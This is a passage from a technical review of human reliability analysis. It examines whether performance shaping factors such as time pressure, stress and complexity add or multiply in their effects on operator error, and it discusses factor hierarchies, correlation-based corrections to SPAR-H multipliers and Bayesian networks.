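| Neither | 60 seconds | 0.13% |
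| One of the two | 70 seconds | 2.3% |
| Both | 80 seconds | 15.9% |

Adding the separate increases in the failure rate would give 4.4% for a crew facing both factors, and multiplying would give 38%. A researcher who timed the crews would correctly report that the effects on time add. An analyst who took that finding as support for adding error probabilities would get an estimate less than a third of the true failure rate.

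### Dial readings in a centrifuge

Error rates for all the combinations are more informative. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, has one table, IDTABLE-22, for studies that varied two or more factors separately and together. Its sample entry comes from an experiment in which pilots with long centrifuge experience read aircraft instrument dials at different brightness levels and at accelerations of two or four times normal gravity. The last two columns here are calculated from the error rates.

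| Luminance (candelas per square metre) | Misread at 2G | Misread at 4G | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 7% | 7% | 1.0 | 0 points |
| 15 | 7% | 15% | 2.1 | 8 points |
| 1.5 | 10% | 20% | 2.0 | 10 points |
| 0.15 | 20% | 45% | 2.3 | 25 points |
| 0.015 | 50% | 63% | 1.3 | 13 points |

If the effects of acceleration and dimness added, the difference would be the same in every row, whereas if they multiplied, the ratio would be the same. Over the three middle rows the ratio is close to constant while the difference triples, so multiplication fits well there, but it fails for the brightest and dimmest dials. Pilots reading the brightest dials made no more errors at 4G than at 2G. With the dimmest dials they already misread half, so the error rate could not double twice. Using odds instead of rates does not give a constant ratio either, since going from 2G to 4G multiplies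 the odds of error by 1.0, 2.3, 2.3, 3.3 and 1.7 in successive rows.

An analyst's verdict on the two rules would depend on which row counts as ordinary. Suppose it is the brightest. Acceleration then has no effect alone, so its multiplier is 1, and the sum and the product make the same prediction for a dial at 0.15: 20%, the rate for dimness alone. The pilots misread 45%. Suppose instead that 15 is the ordinary level. The same dial then gives

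product: 7% × (15 / 7) × (20 / 7) = 43%

sum: 7% + 8% + 13% = 28%

and the product is nearly right. For the dimmest dial, starting again from 15, the product gives an impossible 107% and the sum 58%, against an observed 63%.

The pilots could probably see the bright dials better than they needed to, so acceleration could reduce their vision somewhat without causing errors, but they would have had no such margin with a dim dial. A condition that looks harmless when tested alone can therefore cause many errors when combined with another, and neither rule can predict this from a multiplier of 1.

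The entry gives no counts of readings, so the two equal rates of 7% at the top may be partly due to chance. It also has no row for normal gravity. Xing and colleagues also note that the pilots may have been short of time.

They define "no interaction" to mean that the combined weight of two factors "is simply the sum of the individual weights". Taken literally, this means that two conditions that do nothing, each with a weight of 1, would together double the error rate. The IDHEAS-ECA formula avoids this by adding only the excess of each weight over 1. In the dial data, dimming the dials from 150 to 15 and raising the acceleration to 4G each have a weight of 1. The literal sum predicts 14%, very near the observed 15%, but the match is accidental because the sum counts the baseline twice.

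### The same weakness or a different one

Whether two conditions strain the same ability may matter more than whether they belong to different factors. Xing and colleagues reproduce figures from Prinzo and colleagues, who analysed thousands of radio transmissions in which pilots read back air traffic control instructions. The pilots made errors in 3.6% of readbacks when a transmission contained 5 key items, 11% when it contained 11 and 32% when it contained 17.

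This study varied only one factor, but its results can be used to estimate the combined effect of two conditions that add to the same load. Suppose that bad weather adds six items to a five-item message, and a runway change adds another six. Either alone raises the error rate from 3.6% to 11%, an increase of 7.4 points or a multiplier of 3.06. Both together raise it to 32%. Adding the two increases gives 18%, applying both multipliers gives 34%, and multiplying the odds gives 29%. Applying both multipliers comes closest because, over this range, each extra item raises the error rate by a roughly constant proportion.

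Stress may have caused part of that rise, because the transmissions came from both normal and emergency operations, and controllers may have sent longer messages in emergencies. If so, the multiplier for message length would change, and the example would be a less exact guide to how two additions would affect a message sent in normal operations.

An experiment by Altmann and colleagues, also in IDHEAS-DATA, gives some support to adding effects when conditions create separate ways to fail. People carried out a memorised sequence of steps on a computer, with occasional interruptions. A 22-second interruption raised the rate at which they lost their place from 2% to 14%, but the rate at which they carried out the right step incorrectly stayed at 2%.

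If bad labels tripled this second rate, to 6%, and left the first unchanged, the total rate for both kinds of error would be 4% in ordinary conditions, 16% after an interruption and 8% with bad labels. With both conditions present it would be 14% + 6% = 20%, which is also the result of adding the two effects. Multiplying them gives 32%. The label effect is invented, but the experiment did find a condition of the kind assumed here, which sharply raises one kind of error and leaves another unchanged.

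### Korean simulator records

NARA's developer recalled larger joint effects, but also told Baweja and colleagues that the team had looked for relationships between factors and got no robust results from either its limited data or its sessions with experts. The developer thought that the interactions depended on the scenario and that good teamwork, for example, could compensate for time pressure and stress.

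Kim, Park and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating HEPs and PSF Effects Using Full-Scope Simulator Data*, come closer to a measurement. They used 223 records of training sessions in replicas of Korean control rooms and noted whether operators carried out each instruction in the procedures correctly. For each type of error, they then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates a multiplier on the odds of error for each condition in the model, holding the others constant.

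The most useful of their models concerns shift supervisors who failed to tell an operator to work a control when the procedure called for it. This happened 52 times in 845 opportunities. A confusing instruction, meaning one with a negative or an "or" in it, multiplied the odds of omission by 20.7. Having the scenario in the current training programme multiplied them by 0.040, which makes a lack of such training a multiplier of about 25. For an abnormal situation short of an emergency, with the model's other conditions absent, the coefficients give these probabilities:

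| Scenario in training | Instruction | Odds of omission | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Clear | 0.0040 | 0.4% |
| Yes | Confusing | 0.083 | 7.6% |
| No | Clear | 0.099 | 9.0% |
| No | Confusing | 2.05 | 67% |

Bad wording and missing training appear to be very harmful in combination. Adding their separate effects on the probability would give only 16%, while multiplying the probabilities would give 173%.

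But the 67% comes from the model's formula, as the joint effect did in the SHERPA simulation, not from a count of what untrained crews did with confusing instructions. The model has no term for an interaction between wording and training, so it multiplies their odds regardless of what happened when the two coincided. Testing the figure would require checking whether supervisors omitted the direction in about two-thirds of the cases where both conditions were present. If they omitted it in a fifth, adding the effects would have been the better rule.

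Kim and colleagues call their study preliminary and acknowledge that some coefficients are very large. For example, when operators worked simple controls, a confusing instruction appeared to multiply the odds of an incorrect action by 1.2 billion. The coefficients imply that the only two such errors both occurred in about 30 attempts with confusing instructions, which leaves an error rate of zero in the other 625 or so. A regression can represent a rate of zero only by making the odds ratio enormous. Kim and colleagues therefore discuss only the error types with at least eight cases.

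Nobody designed the training sessions as an experiment, and the conditions overlapped. Crews misdiagnosed the fault in 8 of 31 attempts, and each additional component they had to control multiplied the odds of misdiagnosis by 2.4. But the situations with many failures were also urgent, and neither the procedures nor the instruments indicated the cause. The factor of 2.4 may well include the effects of time pressure and poor information, even though it came from a regression.

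One factor could also raise the odds of one kind of error and lower the odds of another. Some procedure steps require the crew to keep watching for a condition and act whenever it arises. In these steps, the odds that the supervisor would omit a direction were 39 times as high, but the odds of a wrong direction were only 0.06 times as high. Kim and colleagues suggest that the omissions may have removed opportunities for wrong directions, or that the kinds of steps in the sample may explain the result.

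Experience is the factor most likely to have a true interaction with stress or time pressure. Boring (2024) and a co-author propose an "Experience-Performance Impact Curve", in which experience changes how much time pressure harms an operator's decisions. The curve is consistent with THERP's figures for novices, but it is a conceptual framework. To test it, researchers would have to observe both novice and experienced crews working with ample time and with little time.

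### Where each rule fits

For mild conditions such as moderate heat and noise, the experiments don't show whether adding or multiplying is more accurate, and an analyst loses little by using either. The choice matters when conditions have large effects, and the reviews' preference for addition doesn't justify adding error probabilities in general. When two conditions strain the same ability and errors are still uncommon, the better guess is to multiply their effects on the probability of error or, nearly equivalently, on the odds. The readbacks and the middle of the dial data both support this, though the evidence is limited. Adding is better when the conditions cause separate kinds of error. When one condition offsets another, neither rule works, and the analyst needs a figure for the combination itself.

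These distinctions do not match the lists of factors. Time pressure may make an operator forget a step or may leave no time to finish, and it could combine differently with stress in each case. The expert panels behind IDHEAS-At Power, a related method for plants in operation, dealt with this by judging each combination as a whole. A developer told Baweja and colleagues that the combined effects were neither strictly additive nor multiplicative. Judging whole combinations avoids applying a false rule, but it relies on the panel's opinion about situations that few of its members can have seen often.

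NARA's developer proposed experiments on three factors at a time, and Baweja and colleagues took up the idea. They do not mention a statistical advantage of this design, which is that it can take far fewer attempts to tell whether effects add or multiply. For a task with a nominal error probability of 0.001 and conditions that each multiply it by 5, the error probability under two conditions would be 0.9% if the effects add and 2.5% if they multiply. An experimenter would need roughly 400 attempts with both conditions present to tell these apart. With three conditions, the probabilities would be 1.3% and 12.5%, and about two dozen attempts would be enough.

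Measuring the error rate for each condition alone takes the most attempts. At an error rate of 0.5%, 2,000 attempts yield about ten errors, and the ordinary condition needs 10,000 for the same number. Licensed crews in a full simulator will never supply that many. Volunteers doing a simple task on a computer could, but their errors may not combine as a crew's do. An experimenter would also have to choose which factors to combine, since SPAR-H's eight factors alone make 56 sets of three. Time, stress and complexity are the obvious set to test first.

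## Hierarchies and non-overlapping sets of factors

Until someone measures how short time, stress and complexity combine, an analyst could avoid double counting by changing the list of factors so that no condition fits under two of them. Proposed lists range from three factors to fifty. One is a hierarchy in which the analyst can merge detailed factors into broader ones when data are scarce.

### Two meanings of "orthogonal"

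Researchers usually say they want an "orthogonal" set of factors, but they use the word in two senses. It can mean that the factors' definitions don't overlap, so no condition counts under more than one factor, or that the factors' ratings are uncorrelated. In *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors*, Groth warns against confusing the two senses, because factors with separate definitions can still influence each other.

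In the invented population of crews, the definitions of short time and stress did not overlap, yet the two had a correlation of 0.6. Rewriting the definitions would not have changed the correlation, because the two conditions tended to occur together.

Uncorrelated factors can also overlap. Suppose 9% of crews have a confusing display, which counts under both factor A and factor B. Another 21% have a problem that counts only under A, and another 21% have one that counts only under B. Each factor is then adverse for 30% of crews, and both are adverse for 9%. This is the share expected by chance (0.3 × 0.3), so the correlation is zero, but the analyst still counts every confusing display twice.

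Groth overlooks this possibility when she sorts her factors into six groups, finds low correlations between most of them, and takes this as a sign that their definitions are separate. They may well be separate, but low correlations cannot show that they are.

### Galyean's three factors

Galyean (2006), in *Orthogonal PSF taxonomy for human reliability analysis*, proposed the shortest of these lists. According to Boring, Galyean thought it misguided to keep adding factors and held that three could account for all of human performance: the individual, the organisation and the environment. With so few, the factors could be orthogonal, and analysts would no longer count effects twice.

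Boring compared this proposal with the correlations he had found among SPAR-H ratings. The correlations suggested two clusters. One contained available time, stress, complexity, experience and fitness for duty, and the other contained procedures, ergonomics and work processes. He acknowledged that the clusters do not match Galyean's three factors exactly.

The mismatch is a more serious problem for Galyean's list than Boring suggests. Boring assigns available time to the environment and stress partly to the individual, so the correlation of 0.67 between time and stress in diagnosis links two of Galyean's three factors. An analyst could therefore still count a shortage of time twice, under the environment and again, as stress, under the individual.

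### How many factors an analyst needs

Boring argues that the right number of factors depends on the stage of the analysis. A long list helps an analyst look for possible errors, because it may remind the analyst of one they would otherwise miss. The number hardly matters when the analyst places those errors in the plant's risk model. A few factors are enough for a rough estimate of which errors deserve closer study. More factors can refine the estimate, but only if their multipliers have a sound basis in data.

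Designers need the most detail, because being told that a new control room may worsen the operators' "environment" does not help them improve the design. Boring describes a trial method with a more useful list, which replaces the single ergonomics factor with nine usability rules, such as consistency, clearly marked exits and good error messages. Each rule has its own multiplier, which is 10 if the design follows the rule poorly.

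This list is good for finding faults, but multiplying its ratings can count the same fault twice. Abbreviations that change from one screen to the next could be rated as inconsistent and also as a failure to speak the users' language, which would multiply the error probability by 100. A third poor rating would raise the multiplier to 1,000, and an action with a nominal error probability of 0.001 would then be certain to fail. Boring presents the method as a proof of concept with unvalidated multipliers. A design team could still use the nine rules to find faults and a single ergonomics rating to estimate the error probability.

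### Fifty factors for a simulated crew

Chang and Mosleh (2007) needed much more detail in *Cognitive modeling and dynamic probabilistic simulation of operating crew response* because they were designing a computer model, IDAC (Information, Decision and Action in Crew context), which simulates how a control-room crew responds to an accident. An expert can mentally allow for overlap between two factors, but a program needs explicit rules. Chang and Mosleh therefore define 50 factors in 11 groups and try to keep the definitions from overlapping, a task they call extremely difficult.

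For example, they distinguish two kinds of load. "Time-constraint load" depends on the time operators think they have relative to the time they think they need. "Task-related load" covers the number, complexity and importance of the tasks and the accuracy they require, all per unit of time. An operator with one simple task and barely a minute to do it has a high time-constraint load and a low task-related load. An operator handling six difficult tasks at once, with hours to spare, has the reverse.

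Chang and Mosleh describe the factors within each group as independent and allow for dependence only between groups. Time load and task load belong to the same group, but they are unlikely to be independent in practice, even though their definitions may be separate. If a crew has half as long to do the same twelve tasks, task load rises because the number of tasks per minute doubles, and time load rises because the time available falls relative to the time required. Groth, who based her hierarchy partly on IDAC, found a correlation of 0.53 between the two loads in reports of errors.

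IDAC explicitly represents influences between groups of factors. The operator's perception of the situation affects strains such as time-constraint load, these affect stress, and stress affects attention and bias. Influence runs only in this direction within one time step of the simulation, though stress can also change what the operator notices or does, with consequences in the next step. This suits the frightened crew better than multiplying separate ratings, because the model can derive the stress from the shortage of time. In 2007, however, Chang and Mosleh were still working out how to quantify the factors.

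### A hierarchy that can expand or collapse

Groth combined IDAC's structure with data from HERA, a database of human errors in nuclear plants run by the NRC and Idaho National Laboratory. HERA has 11 factors with more than 250 specific entries beneath them, many of which overlap. Inadequate supervision, for example, appears under both work processes and team dynamics, so one failing by a supervisor could make both factors adverse.

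Groth sorted the entries into six groups: organisation, team, person, machine, situation and stressors. Each group contains more specific factors, some of which are divided further. She put direct supervision under team and the decisions of distant managers under organisation. About 40% of the HERA entries could still have gone under more than one of the new factors. She had to read the comments on individual errors to place these entries, and another researcher might have placed some of them differently.

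Groth and Mosleh (2012), in *A data-informed PIF hierarchy for model-based Human Reliability Analysis*, published a hierarchy of performance-influencing factors (PIFs) that analysts can collapse or expand, intended to help them combine different types of data. For example, one report may record only that a crew lacked adequate resources, while another records a missing procedure. Because the first report doesn't specify whether a procedure or a tool was missing, analysts can make the two comparable only by counting both towards the broad factor for resources, which loses some of the detail in the second.

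### One error at three levels

An example from Groth shows what collapsing the hierarchy does to a rating. One crew had trained together only on start-up activities. It made an error in an event that involved stopping a cooldown, and the HERA analysis found that the staffing arrangement had affected the crew's communications, teamwork and stress. Groth cites this as a case of inadequate staffing. Under her definitions, an analyst could code all the evidence as follows:

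| Evidence | Detailed factor | Nine-factor version | Six-group version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crew had trained together only on start-up | Staffing | Organisational culture | Organisation |
| Training had not established consistent use of procedures for stopping a cooldown | Training programme | Training | Organisation |
| Communications suffered | Communication | Team | Team |
| Teamwork suffered | Team coordination | Team | Team |
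| The crew felt stress | Perceived severity, urgency or responsibility | Loads and perceptions | Stressors |

The same error involves five adverse factors at the detailed level, four in the nine-factor version and three in the six-group version. Groth does not use multipliers, but if every adverse factor had a multiplier of 2, the combined multiplier would be 32, 16 or 8. Collapsing the hierarchy lowers the estimate whether or not there was double counting in the detailed version.

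Some double counting could remain even in the six-group version. The staffing arrangement contributed to both the poor teamwork and the stress, so a single decision by the organisation helped to make three groups adverse. That decision could still count under both the organisation and the individual in Galyean's list.

### From 158 errors to nine factors

The nine-factor version came from an analysis of 158 human errors in 29 events, 25 of them from HERA and four from an earlier study. Groth coded each factor as 1 if it was inadequate and 0 if it was adequate or the report gave no indication. She points out that errors from the same event are related, so in theory she had only 29 independent data points.

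She measured the relationships between factors with tetrachoric correlations. This method assumes that each 0 or 1 indicates which side of a threshold an underlying continuous quantity falls on, and estimates the correlation between those quantities. Tetrachoric correlations tend to be larger than ordinary ones. If two factors are each inadequate in half the errors, a tetrachoric correlation of 0.55 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.37. Her figures are therefore not directly comparable with those from the Korean event reports.

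Her procedure has five main steps before the analyst assigns any probabilities:

1. Merge any factor that was inadequate in fewer than 10% of the errors with others at the same level. Split any that was inadequate in more than 90%.
2. Calculate the correlations and merge factors that have several above 0.95 in either direction, since these probably reflect a lack of data.
3. Run a factor analysis and look for impossible results, such as a correlation above 1. Merge the factor with the worst one and repeat until none remain.
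4. Connect factors whose correlation exceeds 0.3 if experts judge that one influences the other, and have the experts choose the direction.
5. Treat the groups from the factor analysis as error contexts, the especially error-prone combinations that Groth was looking for.

The first three steps, together with her judgements about which factors belonged together, produced this set:

| Factor | What it includes |
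|---|---|
| Training | The plant's training programme |
| Organisational culture | Safety culture, management, correction of known problems |
| Resources | Procedures, tools, necessary information |
| Team | Communication, coordination, cohesion, direct supervision, awareness of roles |
| Attitude | Morale and motivation, bias, attention |
| Knowledge | Skills, experience, familiarity with the situation, physical and psychological abilities |
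| Machine | Displays and controls, system responses |
| Loads and perceptions | Time load, task load, other loads, perceived severity, urgency and responsibility |
| Complexity | Task complexity, hardware and software conditions |

"Loads and perceptions" puts time pressure and much of what SPAR-H calls stress back into one factor, as in the 1995 version of SPAR-H. Complexity remains separate, but its correlation with the merged factor is 0.46.

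The correlations support some of the mergers better than others. Before the merger, time load correlated at 0.53 with task load and 0.55 with perceptions of the situation. Attention correlated at 0.65 with task load and −0.10 with morale, but Groth put attention and morale together under attitude because deliberate inattention can be a sign of poor attitude.

The factor analysis of the nine factors then gave four error contexts:

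- inadequate training and teamwork, heavy loads and high complexity
- poor organisational culture and attitude, but adequate knowledge
- poor attitude, heavy loads and high complexity, but adequate organisational culture
- inadequate resources and high complexity

Groth interprets the second context as experienced staff becoming careless in an organisation that tolerates carelessness. This is hard to confirm because the merged attitude factor includes attention and the merged knowledge factor includes freedom from fatigue. The same pattern could come from competent, well-rested people whose attention slipped.

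The statistical support for four contexts is also weak. Groth reports a p-value of 0.015 for a test in which a low value counts against the model. The model passes at the 1% threshold she chose but would fail at the more usual 5%. She says that her models should not be used to make definitive statements about the factors. She also could not measure how much each context raises the chance of error, because HERA had too little detail about successful actions. Experts would have to supply those figures until better data are available.

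### What broad factors hide

Merging factors can conceal the problem a plant needs to fix. The nine-factor version counts fatigue as inadequate knowledge, so a manager who acts on that rating may order more training when workers need sleep. It omits the physical environment, which had too little data to stand alone and did not correlate well enough with any other factor to justify a merger. The omission reflects how rarely reports mentioned a poor environment and is not evidence of how much harm one does.

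The groups also differ between datasets. Training is grouped with time and stress in Boring's SPAR-H ratings, with procedures in the Korean reports, and with teamwork, loads and complexity in Groth's error data. The three analyses used different factor lists and grouping methods, so the variation may come from the methods as well as from the plants. Whatever the cause, none of the analyses is a sound basis for a standard list.

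### A merged factor needs its own multiplier

Merging two factors leaves open what multiplier the new one should have. In the invented population, short time and stress each multiply the error probability by 5. Suppose an analyst merges them into a factor called "pressure", which is adverse when either condition is present. That is the case in 26.4% of situations, where the average error probability is

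(0.128 × 0.005 + 0.136 × 0.025) / 0.264 = 0.0153

The correct multiplier for pressure is therefore about 15. Keeping the old value of 5 would make the average estimate a third of what it should be, and multiplying the two old values would make it too high. But 15 is correct only on average. It is three times the right value for crews facing one condition and about 40% too low for crews facing both.

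A merged multiplier may also be wrong for another plant. If short time and stress were each as common there as before but unrelated, fewer of the crews under pressure would face both, and the merged multiplier would be about 7 instead of 15. The two conditional multipliers would each still be 5. An analyst who has reliable conditional multipliers and knows which conditions apply should therefore keep the factors separate.

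SLIM's rule for merging highly correlated scales raises a similar problem with weights. In the earlier SLIM example, time pressure had a weight of 0.4 and stress a weight of 0.2. If the two ratings always agree, a merged scale with a weight of 0.6 gives every task the same index as before. Worsening the ratings by five points still multiplies the error probability by 32, so any double counting remains. If the experts decide that stress only reflected the time pressure, they could give the merged scale a weight of 0.4 and divide the remaining 0.2 among the other factors. With the constants unchanged, the same five-point change would then multiply the error probability by 10. This reduction comes from the change in weight, which the experts could have made without merging the scales.

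The correlation that prompts the merger may be due to chance if the experts rate only a few tasks. With six tasks, two unrelated scales will have a correlation stronger than 0.8, positive or negative, about one time in twenty.

### Testing a hierarchy

Groth expects her hierarchy to make ratings more consistent, partly because it links unobservable factors, such as attitude, to observable behaviour, such as compliance with rules. But her statistical tests measure how well the four error contexts reproduce the correlations in the same 158 errors from which she derived them. The tests do not show whether two analysts would code an error the same way, or whether the nine factors would predict errors in new events.

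Researchers continue to build on the hierarchy. Levine, Al-Douri and Groth (2024), for example, use it in a Bayesian network that models how crews gather information. But Levine's *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis* (2025) still describes a lack of validated models and data in the field.

Researchers could test agreement by having several analysts independently code the same reports, first with the detailed factors and then with the broad ones. Agreement would probably rise with the broader factors because there are fewer ways to disagree, so the researchers would have to correct for chance. To test prediction, they would need records of successes as well as errors. They would also have to set aside whole events instead of single errors, and a fifth of Groth's data would provide only about six events for the test.

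## Correlation adjustments and Bayesian networks

Merging factors discards detail that an analyst may need. An analyst can instead keep the factors separate and account for the relationships between them, either by adjusting the ratings or multipliers of an existing method or by replacing the multiplication with a model of how the factors affect one another.

The Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM), which Erik Hollnagel published in 1998, adjusts the ratings of its nine conditions because some of them depend on others. The conditions include available time, the number of simultaneous goals and the quality of crew collaboration. When most of the conditions that affect a given condition have the same rating, its rating is changed to match. For example, if an analyst has judged available time to be unremarkable, but most of the conditions that affect it are poor, the analyst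 changes its rating to poor.

This rule is useful when the analyst knows little about the time available, because the other ratings are evidence about it. But it doesn't prevent double counting and may add to it. *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors* describes CREAM's basic version, in which the combination of ratings places a task in one of four overlapping ranges of error probability. The best range runs from 0.000005 to 0.01 and the worst from 0.1 to 1. One more poor rating can move the task towards a worse range even though the analyst has learned nothing new about the crew.

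### Reducing the multipliers

Takao and colleagues leave the ratings alone and reduce the multipliers, attributing part of complexity's apparent effect to stress. If errors are *N* times as likely as usual when complexity is high, *x* is the multiplier for complexity alone and *y* is the average multiplier for the accompanying stress, then

*x* × *y* = *N*

To find *y*, they assume that the two multipliers vary across situations according to a joint normal distribution, in which the average of one changes in a straight line with the other. They also assume that the two are equally spread out, and their published results imply that both have an average of 1. With a correlation of *r*, this gives

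*y* = 1 + *r* × (*x* − 1)

and substituting it into the first equation gives

*r* × *x*² + (1 − *r*) × *x* − *N* = 0

For a multiplier of 5 and the published correlation of 0.588, the solution is *x* = 2.59 for complexity and *y* = 1.93 for the accompanying stress, which multiply to 5. If the correlation is 0, *y* is 1 and *x* is 5. If the correlation is 1, *x* and *y* are both √5, or about 2.24. If high complexity and extreme stress always occurred together, the data could show only their combined effect, a fivefold increase in errors, which two multipliers of √5 reproduce.

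The adjustment can be tested on the invented population of crews, because its true multipliers are known. A researcher who ignored stress found a marginal multiplier of 14.1 for short time, and the correlation between stress and short time was 0.6. The adjustment reduces 14.1 to 4.5, close to the true conditional multiplier of 5. For a crew facing both conditions, it gives a combined multiplier of about 20, compared with a true value of 25 and an unadjusted product of 199. But if the analyst starts with the correct conditional multipliers of 5, the adjustment reduces each to 2.57 and the combined multiplier to 6.6, so it is justified only for marginal multipliers.

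The other assumptions cause smaller problems. SPAR-H's stress multipliers are 1, 2 and 5, so they can average 1 only if every crew is at the nominal level. Stress would then not vary, and it could not be correlated with anything. In the invented population the multipliers averaged 1.8, so the adjustment gave 4.5 instead of 5.

The formula is also very sensitive to weak correlations. A correlation of only 0.1 reduces a multiplier of 5 to 3.88, and the product of two such multipliers from 25 to 15. In a sample of 64 events, two unrelated factors would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 40% of the time. Takao and colleagues consider only correlations from 0 to 1. For a multiplier of 5, the equation has no solution when the correlation is below about −0.06, because *y* then falls as *x* rises and their product never reaches 5.

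The formula can also give too low a result when the two multipliers differ, as they do for the crew with barely adequate time (10) and extreme stress (5). With the published correlation of 0.651, it reduces the multipliers to 3.66 for time and 2.52 for stress. Together they multiply the nominal 0.01 by 9.2, for an error probability of 0.092. But the premise was that crews with barely adequate time, some stressed and some calm, fail ten times as often as usual on average. If stress does any harm, the combined multiplier for the stressed crews must be higher than 10. Allowing for the wider spread of the time multipliers raises it only to 9.6, which is still too low. Takao and colleagues did not meet this problem because they applied the method to complexity and stress, whose highest multipliers are equal.

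### Weights from correlations and from experts

Su, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Dependent Performance Shaping Factors in SPAR-H*, adjust all eight factors at once. They use correlations from 89 events involving human error at Chinese nuclear plants, and calculate a weight for each factor in three steps:

1. Take the factor's correlation with each of the other seven, ignore the sign, and subtract it from 1.
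2. Add up the seven results to get the factor's total independence.
3. Divide by the largest total that any factor has.

The adjusted multiplier is then

1 + weight × (multiplier − 1)

This is HEART's formula for applying part of a multiplier, but the weight comes from correlations instead of the analyst's judgement. Stress has the lowest weight, 0.84, mainly because it correlates at 0.681 with complexity and 0.564 with fitness for duty. Procedures have the highest weight, which is 1 by construction.

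Su and colleagues try the method on a SPAR-H example in which a crew must restore cooling to a shut-down reactor. For the diagnosis, the crew has high stress (multiplier 2), high experience (0.5), good procedures (0.5) and a poor interface (10). Adding the action part gives a standard error probability of 0.05125. The method lowers this by 8%, to 0.04726.

This reduction probably does not remove any double counting. Stress has a low weight because of its links with complexity, fitness for duty and available time, but all three are nominal in this example, with a multiplier of 1, so they did not raise the estimate. The method would apply the same discount to stress if complexity were also high, which is when a discount might be needed.

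The method also wrongly ignores the signs of the correlations. It treats the correlation of −0.320 between ergonomics and work processes in the Chinese data as overlap. But a negative correlation makes marginal multipliers too small, so a correction should raise them.

Dividing by the largest total creates a third problem, because each weight then reflects only how correlated a factor is relative to the others. If every pair of factors had a correlation of 0.9, all eight totals would be equal, every weight would be 1, and the method would change nothing.

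For the crew with barely adequate time and extreme stress, SPAR-H gives an error probability of 0.5. Su and colleagues' weights give 0.41, and Takao and colleagues' formula gives 0.092. The two corrections address the same problem, but their results differ more than fourfold, and neither uses information about why the crew is stressed.

Su and colleagues take their method's general agreement with an earlier one by Xu and colleagues as a sign that their method is effective. The earlier method derives its weights from expert opinion and gives 0.04891 for the reactor example. But both methods use the same formula to apply the weights, and there is no observed failure rate to compare either result with. The methods also differ on stress, the factor that matters most here, which ranks fourth of eight for independence in the earlier method and last in the newer one.

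De Ambroggi and Trucco also use experts, but ask them for more than one number per factor. The experts first draw a network showing which factors influence which. They then compare factors in pairs, judging how much more one matters than the other, and the Analytic Network Process turns these comparisons into weights. Each weight combines a factor's direct influence on performance with its indirect influence through other factors. For a shortage of time, the indirect part would include the harm done by the stress it causes.

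This separates the two quantities that SPAR-H's multiplier for time may combine. In a case study of air traffic control, De Ambroggi and Trucco found that allowing for the dependencies changed the factors' weights considerably. The split still depends entirely on the experts' judgment of how much short time would harm a crew that stayed calm. The weights also describe the factors in general, so an analyst who has observed the crew's stress should leave out the indirect part of the weight for short time.

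### A network of time, stress and error

A Bayesian network can make that distinction. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table giving each variable's probabilities for every state of the variables that point to it. For the invented population, an arrow runs from short time to stress, and an arrow runs from each of them to error. The network needs three tables:

| Variable | Situation | Probability |
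|---|---|---|
| Short time | Any | 0.20 |
| Stress | Time is short | 0.68 |
| Stress | Time is not short | 0.08 |
| Error | Neither condition | 0.001 |
| Error | One condition | 0.005 |
| Error | Both conditions | 0.025 |

The probability of any complete situation is the product of one entry from each table. Short time, stress and an error occur together with a probability of 0.20 × 0.68 × 0.025 = 0.0034. To answer a question, the analyst enters what is known, and the software adds up the probabilities of the situations consistent with it.

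If the analyst knows only that time is short, the network reproduces the average found earlier for such crews:

0.68 × 0.025 + 0.32 × 0.005 = 0.0186

An analyst who ignored the stress would report 0.005, and one who assumed it would report 0.025. The network's estimate lies between the two until the analyst learns the crew's state, then rises to 0.025 if the crew is stressed or falls to 0.005 if it is calm. The tables stay the same. The network uses the link between time and stress only until the analyst observes the stress directly.

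The analyst can also reason backwards from an error to its likely circumstances. Errors occur in 0.4776% of all situations, and situations with both short time and an error make up 0.20 × 0.0186 = 0.372%. Given an error, the probability that time was short is therefore

0.00372 / 0.004776 = 0.78

although time is short in only 20% of situations. If an investigator then establishes that the crew was calm, the probability falls to 0.30. An investigator could use such figures to decide what to check first, but they do not show that the shortage of time caused the error.

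The network can also represent the case where short time leads to error only by causing stress. The analyst removes the arrow from short time to error, so the error table depends on stress alone. Time then has no multiplier of its own to combine with the one for stress, so its effect cannot be counted twice.

Choosing the direction of the arrow between time and stress requires information from outside the data. A network with the arrow running from stress to short time, and with suitable tables, would give the same answers so far. The two networks would differ only in predicting the effect of giving crews more time, because the reversed network would predict no change in their stress.

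### Putting SPAR-H into a network

In *Use of a SPAR-H bayesian network for predicting human error probabilities*, Groth and Swiler object that SPAR-H requires analysts to rate every factor, including those that nobody can observe or measure directly. A Bayesian network can use the probability of each of the factor's levels instead of a rating.

Groth and Swiler (2013), in *Use of Limited Data to Construct Bayesian Networks for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, describe how they built a Bayesian network. They had obtained six sources of data on operators' performance, but these recorded different variables and were hard to combine. They took the network's structure from SPAR-H and filled its tables with probabilities from SPAR-H and from experts in an earlier study. They then revised the probabilities with data from the Halden simulator in Norway, writing their own software because existing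 software could not handle some of the fixed rules they needed. They describe the result as the first model in the field to combine an existing method, expert probabilities and simulator data.

Such a network handles missing information better than SPAR-H's convention of setting an unknown factor to 1. But if its error table comes from SPAR-H's product, the double counting remains. For the crew with barely adequate time and extreme stress, an analyst who enters both conditions still gets an error probability of 0.5.

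The network can even double count stress that the analyst has not rated. Suppose the analyst knows that time is barely adequate but knows nothing about the stress, and that 68% of such crews are under extreme stress while the rest are calm. The network gives

0.68 × 0.5 + 0.32 × 0.1 = 0.37

If the multiplier of 10 is conditional, 0.37 is correct and SPAR-H's 0.1 is much too low. If the multiplier is marginal, it already includes the stress that usually accompanies short time, so SPAR-H's 0.1 is correct and the network has counted the stress twice. An arrow between two factors does not show which kind of multiplier the error table contains.

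Simulator data could correct the entry itself. The general method is to treat the existing estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations and add the new ones. Suppose an analyst treats the 0.5 as if five of ten crews had failed. If 20 crews then face both conditions in a simulator and two fail, the revised estimate is (5 + 2) / (10 + 20) = 0.23. The correction works even if nobody knows why the product was wrong. A follow-up by Groth, Smith and Swiler, *A Bayesian method for using simulator data to enhance human error probabilities*, applies Bayesian updating to the probabilities that existing methods assign. But if an analyst updates each combination separately, the data improve only the estimates for combinations that crews faced.

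### A network learned from error reports

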